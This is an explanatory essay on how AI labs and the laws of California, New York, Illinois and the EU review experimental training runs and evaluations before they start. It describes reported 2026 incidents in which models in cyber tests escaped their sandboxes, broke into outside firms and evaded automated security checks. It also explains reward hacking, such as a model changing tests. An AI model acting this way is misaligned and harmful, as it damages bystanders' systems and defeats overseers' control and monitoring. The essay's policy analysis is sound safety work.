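# Hazard review and sign-off for experimental training runs and evaluations at AI labs

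## What hazard review is, and what experimental AI work consists of

A hazard review is a structured search, before work starts, for what could go wrong, how serious it would be, and what would prevent it. At sign-off, which follows the review, a named person or body records the decision that the work may start, along with any conditions. Chemical plants and building sites use procedures of this kind. AI companies carry out their own version before they release a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.

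Long before releasing a model, the company has trained it, tested it thousands of times and often used it internally. Some of this experimental work involves a less restrained version of the model than any customer will use. Whether anyone reviews this work as carefully as the release is a newer question, and is harder to answer from outside the company.

### Hazard, risk and the welder's permit

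Safety specialists distinguish hazards from risks. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from IOSH, a British professional body for safety officers, uses the example of a wet floor. Blocking off the floor makes people less likely to slip, but the hazard remains until someone mops up the water. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, makes the same point about putting a barrier around a spill.

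The distinction between hazard and risk matters for AI because much of the protection around an experiment consists of barriers. A model that can break into computer networks is a hazard wherever it runs. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can reach, lowers the risk but does not remove the hazard.

Welding is an everyday example of review and sign-off. Its sparks can travel and start fires. The American rule, *§ 1910.252 General requirements* in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), lists precautions in the order to try them. If the welder can't readily move the piece to be welded, everything flammable nearby must be moved somewhere safe. Anything that can't be moved must be guarded against heat and sparks. If neither is possible, the welding must not go ahead. Before work begins, the individual responsible for authorising it must inspect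 the area and decide on precautions, and should preferably give permission in a written permit. Where more than a minor fire could develop, someone must stand by with an extinguisher during the job and for at least half an hour afterwards. The rule also forbids welding in some places, such as buildings whose sprinklers are out of order.

Nothing in these provisions depends on what the welder is making or who will buy it. The permit concerns the job.

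Hazard review is more demanding where an accident could be catastrophic. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, applies to plants that handle large quantities of toxic or explosive chemicals. It requires a team to identify and evaluate the hazards and consider what would happen if the controls failed. At least one member must have experience with that particular process, and one must know the method of analysis. The employer then has to resolve the team's recommendations and document how. Before bringing the dangerous chemicals into a new plant, the employer must also confirm that the equipment matches its design, that emergency procedures exist and that the operators have finished their training.

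### How a model is made and tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. Then, in pretraining, they feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or audio, and software adjusts the model's parameters (also known as weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network) to reduce its mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been refined for any particular use.

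Post-training refines the model. Some of it is further training on selected examples, and much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries something and receives a reward or a penalty. People can judge the result, or an automatic check can do so in subjects such as mathematics and programming. An RL environment is a task together with its tools and automatic score. For example, an environment might give the model a broken program, a command line and a set of tests, and reward it when the program passes. The model may also find a way to earn the reward without repairing the program, such as changing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking.

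In a training run of this sort, the model repeatedly operates software, and the run strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations consist of exam questions, while others give the model tools and a long practical task. If the task tests a dangerous capability, such as attacking computer systems, the model has to attempt it in a mock setting for the results to tell developers much.

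Next, the developers combine the model with other software, including filters that block harmful requests and answers, to produce the system that customers will use. Before or alongside release, the company also begins internal deployment, in which its own staff use the model for practical work. This use can be extensive; Anthropic has said that its Claude models write over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

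OpenAI groups all this into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. Approving each run within the research stage, where the least predictable work happens, is a separate matter.

### The review before release

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison shows how much they have in common, and a reader can piece together a typical production review from it.

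Hazard review starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. The most common threat models concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each one, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the danger would become serious. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give people with only basic relevant training meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

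Testers then measure what the model can do and compare the results with the thresholds. If the model has reached a threshold or is getting close to one, the company chooses safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, while others restrict the model in use through filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access.

An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company makes the recommendation, leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's options, which range from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections.

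METR lists nine elements that recur across the policies. All twelve companies promise safeguards on deployment, and nine set capability thresholds. Some elements also apply before release. Eleven policies cover the security of the weights, eight give conditions under which the company would halt development, and evaluations typically take place during training as well as before and after deployment. But none of the nine elements is an approval step for an individual training run or test. Because the list covers what the policies share, any one company may do more. Still, in the typical sequence, evaluations provide evidence and don't themselves require approval.

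### Why experiments are harder to review

A release review examines a model that is more or less finished, whereas an experiment may involve one that is still changing. OpenAI says it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment, the tendency of a model to act as its developers intend, is less certain at that stage.

Researchers also don't know quite what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that performance on tests before release is an unreliable guide to real-world usefulness or risk. People reviewing a release can at least consult those imperfect scores, but people reviewing the test itself must decide how strong the containment should be before the scores exist. They can go by the previous model, or by a copy saved earlier in training, but either may be weaker than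 the one about to run. This is probably the hardest of the differences to get around, because the experiment is meant to provide the missing information.

A researcher running AI experiments may change the model, task, tools or network settings from one day to the next. OpenAI has noted that it can now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its evaluations have to keep up. In chemical plants, the OSHA standard requires the employer to consider how a change to chemicals, equipment or procedures would affect safety, and who has to authorise it, before making the change. The standard exempts only replacements that meet the original specification, and very few changes in a research lab would qualify. Work would stop if a committee had to meet over every change, but if it met only every three months, the set-up would have changed by the time it was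 approved.

### Why testers take the safeguards off

Evaluations often deliberately use what Transformer describes as "helpful-only" variants of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public version. A released model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and usually sits behind filters as well. If it is asked to plan a cyberattack, a low score could mean that it lacks the skill or merely that it refused, and those two findings call for quite different decisions.

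There is a good case for testing a model without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Safeguards are also easier to remove for anyone who has a copy of the weights. A company that tested only the guarded model would learn how well the safeguards worked during the test, but little about what the model could do without them. For this reason, seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluations. The report also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so evaluations could miss dangerous capabilities.

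But the argument justifies removing only the safeguards that would distort the score, mostly refusals and filters. It doesn't justify leaving open a network connection that the test doesn't need, or running the test with nobody watching. The welding rule bans work while the sprinklers are off, and a helpful-only evaluation is a bit like welding with the sprinklers switched off on purpose. That may be defensible if another safeguard takes their place, but somebody has to check that one does.

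### Less hazardous, or only less reviewed?

Companies in every industry stress-test unreleased products, usually without causing trouble for anyone else. Transformer gives the hypothetical example of a carmaker that lets employees race souped-up trucks in a closed arena, where they may hurt themselves but the damage stays inside. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of cyber skills had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, compared this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers. Anthropic and Meta have also revealed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models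 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Having no customers removes some sources of danger and means fewer people can be harmed, but hazards remain. Far fewer people have access to the model, no malicious customers are trying to manipulate it, and staff can stop a run without cutting off anyone's service. However, the model may have no guardrails, and the few people with access have a great deal of it. Transformer raises the possibility that an insider could misuse an unrestricted model or an intruder could get hold of one. Bystanders on the internet are also exposed, even though they aren't customers.

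It is hard for outsiders to tell how much review experimental work receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how companies develop, evaluate and safeguard their most advanced models as limited, particularly for models that stay inside the company. OpenAI, at least, now thinks that starting review at release is too late. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Published company policies are the first place to look for whether having no customers makes experimental work less hazardous or only less reviewed, since they show which runs and tests a company has promised to review.

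## How far company safety policies reach training runs and tests

Company safety policies set their strictest requirements for release. They also apply to some internal deployment, and to training when a model is extremely dangerous or looks likely to become so. Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* nor the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include an approval step for ordinary training experiments or tests with the safeguards off.

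METR's comparison covers twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but a list of shared elements doesn't show what any of these three requires for a particular experiment. More detail is available on OpenAI and Anthropic because both have also publicly described where their controls fell short.

### OpenAI's rules attach to deployments

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dates from April 2025. It covers a new or updated deployment if the model might plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risk. OpenAI's examples are every frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) that it plans to release, agents that substantially extend the capability frontier even if only staff use them, and updates that prove much more capable than expected. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory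 Group decides.

OpenAI's framework also covers training in two other ways. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it applies the framework to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Once a model reaches "Critical", the higher of the framework's two thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. At "High", the lower threshold, security controls apply during development, but most other safeguards can wait until deployment.

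OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model's break-in at one company during a test would fall far short of that. OpenAI says its wider safety work deals with lesser harms, but a reviewer who followed only the framework could rule an experiment out of scope without asking whose network it might reach.

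OpenAI's safety policy addresses small experiments in a footnote. If the company fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below High capability, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This makes sense for a minor product update but is less reassuring for an RL experiment, which researchers may be running to find out whether capability goes up.

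Under the framework, testers should make tests strong by using a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. The framework doesn't specify who must approve such a test or how strong its containment must be. It mentions outside testers as a source of independent evidence but sets no conditions on how they contain the model.

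The framework's entry for High cyber capability warns that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. But the framework requires the accompanying safeguards against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment". A test in a sandbox would not obviously count as that, even if it involved the same model and thousands of attempts.

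### The second framework and the promised rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written largely for regulators. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, and that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. The new framework uses a lower bar for harm, which includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its processes cover externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight.

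OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering decisions about training. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use, and it documents why. If the risk is too high, the framework states that OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added protection, but it has no equivalent provision for stopping training. One general control does apply to experiments. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, with outgoing connections restricted by default, though this leaves open who may change the default for a particular test.

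OpenAI has since conceded that its main framework needs replacing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version by the end of November 2026. In late September, it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants to require during frontier RL training.

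For Critical cyber capability, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of that version, noted that these had not yet been specified. Then, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model.

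OpenAI paused a good deal of work on Astra but let some training and evaluations continue under stricter isolation and monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Whether OpenAI kept to the framework is arguable. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than "reached", and the August requirements might count as the missing standard. But OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It also published the August requirements in a blog post that didn't claim they met the Critical standard, although it had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. The framework has only one clear provision on halting development, and OpenAI was still working out its details after the model existed.

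### Anthropic's reports and thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in July 2026. Since version 3, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, because the world might be less safe if a careful company paused while others carried on. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

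The policy's main review document is the Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models. It is supposed to explain whether the benefits justify the risks of training the models as well as deploying them. Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as covering all its deployed models. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a report and has had to approve the reviewer.

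A report of this kind can usefully examine the company's general approach to training, but it is poorly suited to a researcher's everyday decisions, such as whether to add another tool to a new task or give a test a network connection.

Anthropic's thresholds include two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research and one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The last covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used inside AI companies. An unguarded model in a hacking test could fall outside all of these thresholds, since nobody relies on it and it is supposed to have no access to anything sensitive.

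The automated-research threshold covers experimental work more than the other thresholds do. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. This could reveal a hazardous experiment, perhaps quickly, but only after it had started. Under the matching recommendations for industry, developers would also account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, such as helpful-only models. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations unless other developers do too.

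Internal deployment is a point of dispute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its main policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic has since announced one restriction, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, as The Straits Times reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. A waiting period allows time for a review but doesn't require one.

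### What the texts require

The table below compares the policy texts and leaves out controls that the companies announced elsewhere. Anthropic's row is based on the provisions for capability thresholds and Risk Reports, so "not stated" there means that no such review or decision-maker appears in those provisions.

| Company | Large training runs | Small RL experiments | Tests with safeguards off | Internal deployment | Release |
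|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Required if OpenAI forecasts severe risk before release, or if the model reaches Critical. Leadership decides, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. | Not stated, unless the same triggers apply. | Policy calls for low-refusal models. Approval of the test: not stated. | Required for agents that substantially extend the capability frontier. Leadership decides, advised by the group. | Required for every frontier model. Leadership decides, advised by the group; the board can reverse the decision. |
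| Anthropic | Risk Reports weigh the risks of training. Approval of a single run: not stated. | Not stated. | Not stated. | Risk Reports cover heavily used systems with sensitive access. Who decides: not stated. | Risk Reports cover all deployed models. Who decides: not stated. |

OpenAI's process is less binding than its entries suggest, because its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Still, a release at OpenAI has a named advisory body and a named decision-maker, while a small experiment there may have neither.

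### Where monitoring stopped

A company might do much more in practice than its written policy requires. In August 2026, both companies gave some indication of how much more they had been doing.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs. It acknowledged that it had not applied this monitoring to all training runs with tools, or to all inference (running a model to produce answers or actions) with tools. Evaluations are a form of inference, so OpenAI could give a powerful model tools during a test without the monitoring that would have applied when staff used a similar model for office work.

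Anthropic had a similar gap. From April, the company made a large effort to harden its security, which included moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

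Reviewing a sample of runs afterwards may be enough for studying how a model behaves, but it can't stop a model that is attacking a real computer, and the sample may leave out the run in which the attack happened. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in an outside tester's environment, where a mistake had left internet access open. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards.

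Both companies have since widened their coverage. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all inference with tools. By October, the company was monitoring every frontier RL run and evaluation, along with internal use of its coding product, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

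This new trigger suits experiments better than anything in the *Preparedness Framework*. It depends on what the model can do and whether it has tools, so it applies to a short experiment on a strong model just as it does to a long run. But it still only covers monitoring of work that has begun, and someone else has to ask beforehand whether the experiment should go ahead.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including checking the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. It says it follows these practices itself. Anthropic is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This suggests that, until the controls are in place, an employee could start a weakly protected agent without anyone else noticing or signing off.

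### Do the reasons for starting at release hold up?

Companies had some good reasons for putting their effort where they did. In 2025, OpenAI said its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models could not pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. If a model can't do severe harm, an experiment on it can't either. By August 2026 at the latest, that argument no longer held for cyber capability. It also only ever applied to models that someone had already tested, so it could not show that the first test of a new model would be safe.

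For biological weapons, there is a strong reason to concentrate on release, because it gives more people access to the model, and the model's advice is dangerous mainly when the person receiving it has materials and bad intentions. A sandboxed experiment normally involves no such person, barring a rogue employee. But a model with a command line and a network connection can carry out a cyberattack itself. The *Preparedness Framework* already distinguished between malicious users and misaligned models, but its rules for misaligned models started too late in the process, or at too large a scale, to cover an ordinary test.

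OpenAI chose to monitor internal deployments and frontier RL runs because it considered them the highest-risk work, as they could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. It puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing power being monitored, though this varies a good deal between kinds of work. With that much overhead, it is reasonable to begin with the most dangerous work.

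The ranking, however, seems to have relied on the access people intended a model to have. An isolated test ranks low because the sandbox is supposed to cut the model off from everything outside. The models that reached Hugging Face in July had escaped from such a sandbox, and Anthropic's models used a connection that nobody had meant to leave open. If a sandbox fails, an unguarded model in a hacking test has much the same dangerous combination as an internal agent, without the refusals.

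Anthropic argues against treating evaluations as safer than training runs. Cyber evaluations reward a model for persistence and for finding creative ways around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. If a model tries to leave its sandbox once in every thousand runs, a researcher who watches twenty runs will probably see no attempts, but a test of five thousand runs should produce about five.

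Anthropic's priorities in the spring came from different concerns. Its Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls couldn't handle. Both problems were real, but the resulting work protected Anthropic's systems, not an outside tester's computers. The company says that its internal security played no part in the July incidents. That may well be true, but the gap arose because the company had allowed the model to leave the protected area.

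I think the fair reading of these reasons is that release deserved more review than most experiments, especially while models were weak.

They don't explain why a hacking test on a capable model without safeguards should have had less monitoring than routine coding by the same company's staff.

### Absent or merely unpublished?

A company whose public policy doesn't mention small experiments may have no rule for them, or it may have an internal one. Anthropic, for example, has internal checks that its policy's thresholds don't mention. Its staff built an automated review of all RL environments before and during training runs, and people decided what to do about the ones it flagged. After finding that faulty environments were arriving faster than they could vet them, staff rebuilt the process in April 2026 and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before it entered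 another run.

So small pieces of training did get a form of review, although the table says "not stated" in that column. The review mainly targeted reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. These matter for safety because Anthropic found that training on hackable tasks can make a model more willing to take harmful actions. But a hazard review must also cover what the model could reach during training, as well as whether a task teaches it bad habits.

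OpenAI has also described reviewing individual experiments. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could access the internet. It then reviewed each workload individually to decide whether that workload could safely resume. OpenAI doesn't say who made those decisions or what evidence they needed. This shows that a large lab can review its experiments one at a time, though OpenAI says doing so came at great cost and delay to its research.

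The admissions about monitoring are better evidence of a real gap than a policy's silence, since neither company had much to gain by making them. They don't show whether anyone signed off on the tests, because a manager may have carefully approved a test that nobody then watched. In September, OpenAI said that structured safety documents *should* be required before a frontier RL run continues, which suggests that it had no uniform requirement of that kind before. The public texts don't settle the matter for smaller runs or for tests.

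Internal records could show whether a particular experiment was approved. OpenAI says that it documents the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions, and that employees can ask for a summary. Outsiders have no such right under the company's framework. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times. An assessor in that position could ask whether a particular experiment was approved and check the record.

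## What the law requires before a model is released

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a company to get permission for a particular training run or test. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety policy, which must address internal use. The European Union's AI Act has more detailed duties, but it excludes most research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

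Suppose a large company has trained a research model that it never intends to release. During a test of hacking skills, the model escapes its sandbox, breaks into another firm's servers and copies private files. Nobody is hurt, and the damage totals a few million dollars. The table lists what each law would require of the company.

| Law | Review before the test | Whom the company must tell afterwards | Outside audit | Permission |
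|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Whatever the company's own policy promises | The state's emergency office within 15 days, but only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Whatever the company's own policy promises | A state office within 72 hours, on the same condition | None | None, but the company must have filed a statement |
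| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Whatever the company's own policy promises, from 2028 | The state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, on the same condition | Yearly, from 2028 | None, but the company must have filed a statement |
| EU AI Act | Probably none | Probably nobody | None | None |

### Which experiments the state laws cover

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

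A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold, even if it hasn't released anything. The computing total also includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), so a one-day RL experiment on a finished frontier model still involves a frontier model. But the law doesn't cover a model trained from scratch with less computing power than the threshold, even if it is very good at hacking.

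SB 53 requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Lending a model to an outside organisation mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. This exemption is reasonable for a model that is still in testing, but it also lets a company give an outside tester a model without safeguards and publish nothing. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened under that kind of arrangement.

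The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also limits the law to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The law might never apply to a research model trained and tested entirely in Texas.

### A policy that the company writes itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. One is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". New York goes slightly further by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. Neither law specifies how developers must handle them.

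For large developers, this makes company policies legally enforceable. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company whose framework promised a review before every hacking test would be legally bound to carry it out. If the framework covered internal use only in general terms and didn't mention individual tests, a researcher who started one without approval probably wouldn't have violated it. Specific promises are easier to violate, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep the framework vague.

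It is also unclear whether an experiment counts as internal use, because SB 53 doesn't define the term. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a company could argue that training and testing are development. But in a hacking test, the developer runs the model with tools on a set task, and it is hard to see why this isn't use. The law's explicit mention of models that get around oversight also makes more sense if tests count, since a test is one of the likelier places for that to happen. The argument that training is development looks stronger than the argument that testing is, though RL makes the distinction less clear by having the model operate software as it trains.

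The word "extensively" is also unclear, because the statute gives no number of users or runs. Ten researchers who run a model 50,000 times in a sandbox might be using it extensively, or hardly at all compared with a whole company that uses it for office work.

### Reports to the state

A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York and Illinois have similar requirements, but the state must agree to any other schedule. New York's current guidance requires each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If a developer assesses an experiment in early January, the summary might not reach the state until the end of April, long after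 the experiment ended. If nobody assessed the experiment, the developer may have nothing to summarise.

These summaries are confidential, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests. They could still be useful, because an official who receives one can ask what it is based on. But they don't give anyone outside the company a say before a test begins.

Incident reports have tighter deadlines and a high bar. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

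- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

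A risk is catastrophic only if the incident would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in in the example hurt nobody and caused far less damage than that, so only the provision on deception could apply.

The exception for evaluations covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, whereas a hacking test is normally designed to bring out hacking. A model that hid its escape from the company's monitoring during a hacking test could therefore fall under the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents involved in July had evaded automated security checks at both companies. A developer could reply that evading a check isn't deception, or that a single break-in doesn't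 make a billion-dollar disaster materially more likely. I don't think the law's wording settles this, and the developer decides first.

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours from when it either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The Illinois deadline also runs from reasonable belief, which leaves less room to wait for an internal investigation to finish. In all three states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must be reported to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

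None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the firm whose servers the model broke into. Other laws might, since all three leave existing legal duties in place. But OpenAI evidently sees a gap, because its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for companies to give affected parties prompt written notice of similar incidents. The duty would apply when a model, "during development or evaluation", gets past another organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. It would apply to the example immediately, because it doesn't depend on deaths, billions of dollars in damage or a judgement about future catastrophes.

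SB 53 also protects employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an open network connection while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

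### Filings and audits

Two of the state laws contain a provision that resembles a licence, but under New York's, the state doesn't approve or reject the work. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Because the rule covers development, it applies even to a model that will never be released. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and doesn't describe any model or experiment. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

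Illinois has the same requirement from the same date, but renewal is due every year instead of every two years as in New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also goes further than the other two states' laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency and risk-management requirements, which include following its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

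The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), confirms that California and New York have no equivalent. An auditor could request the records of a particular hacking test and check that the promised review took place. But the audit would come months later, and it would check the company against its own promises. Another law firm, Akerman, notes that SB 315 doesn't on its face let Illinois judge which models are good or bad.

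California may be moving towards outside assessment too. Lehane described two bills that had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to the governor. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. As Lehane described them, the bills would make competent assessors easier to find but wouldn't require a developer to have an experiment assessed before starting it.

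New York is still building up its oversight. Legislators rewrote much of the RAISE Act before it took effect, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amended text as final. The state has since opened its registration portal, and on 17 November the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The office that runs the scheme can add reporting rules without a new statute, including rules on what companies must disclose after an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul has said she will look for ways to build on the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

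On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If the companies appoint their auditors promptly, outside scrutiny could start well before the first Illinois audits. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so neither the government nor an injured firm can use it to compel that scrutiny.

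### Research and the EU AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development work on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, so a model escaping from its sandbox doesn't fit the description well.

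Other parts of the Act cover earlier stages of a model's life. Article 53 requires companies that put general-purpose models on the market to keep technical documentation, including on how they trained and tested them. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, protect them from theft and intrusion, and assess and reduce risks that may come from development as well as from release and use. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission.

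Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the law. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at chosen points during development. They have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

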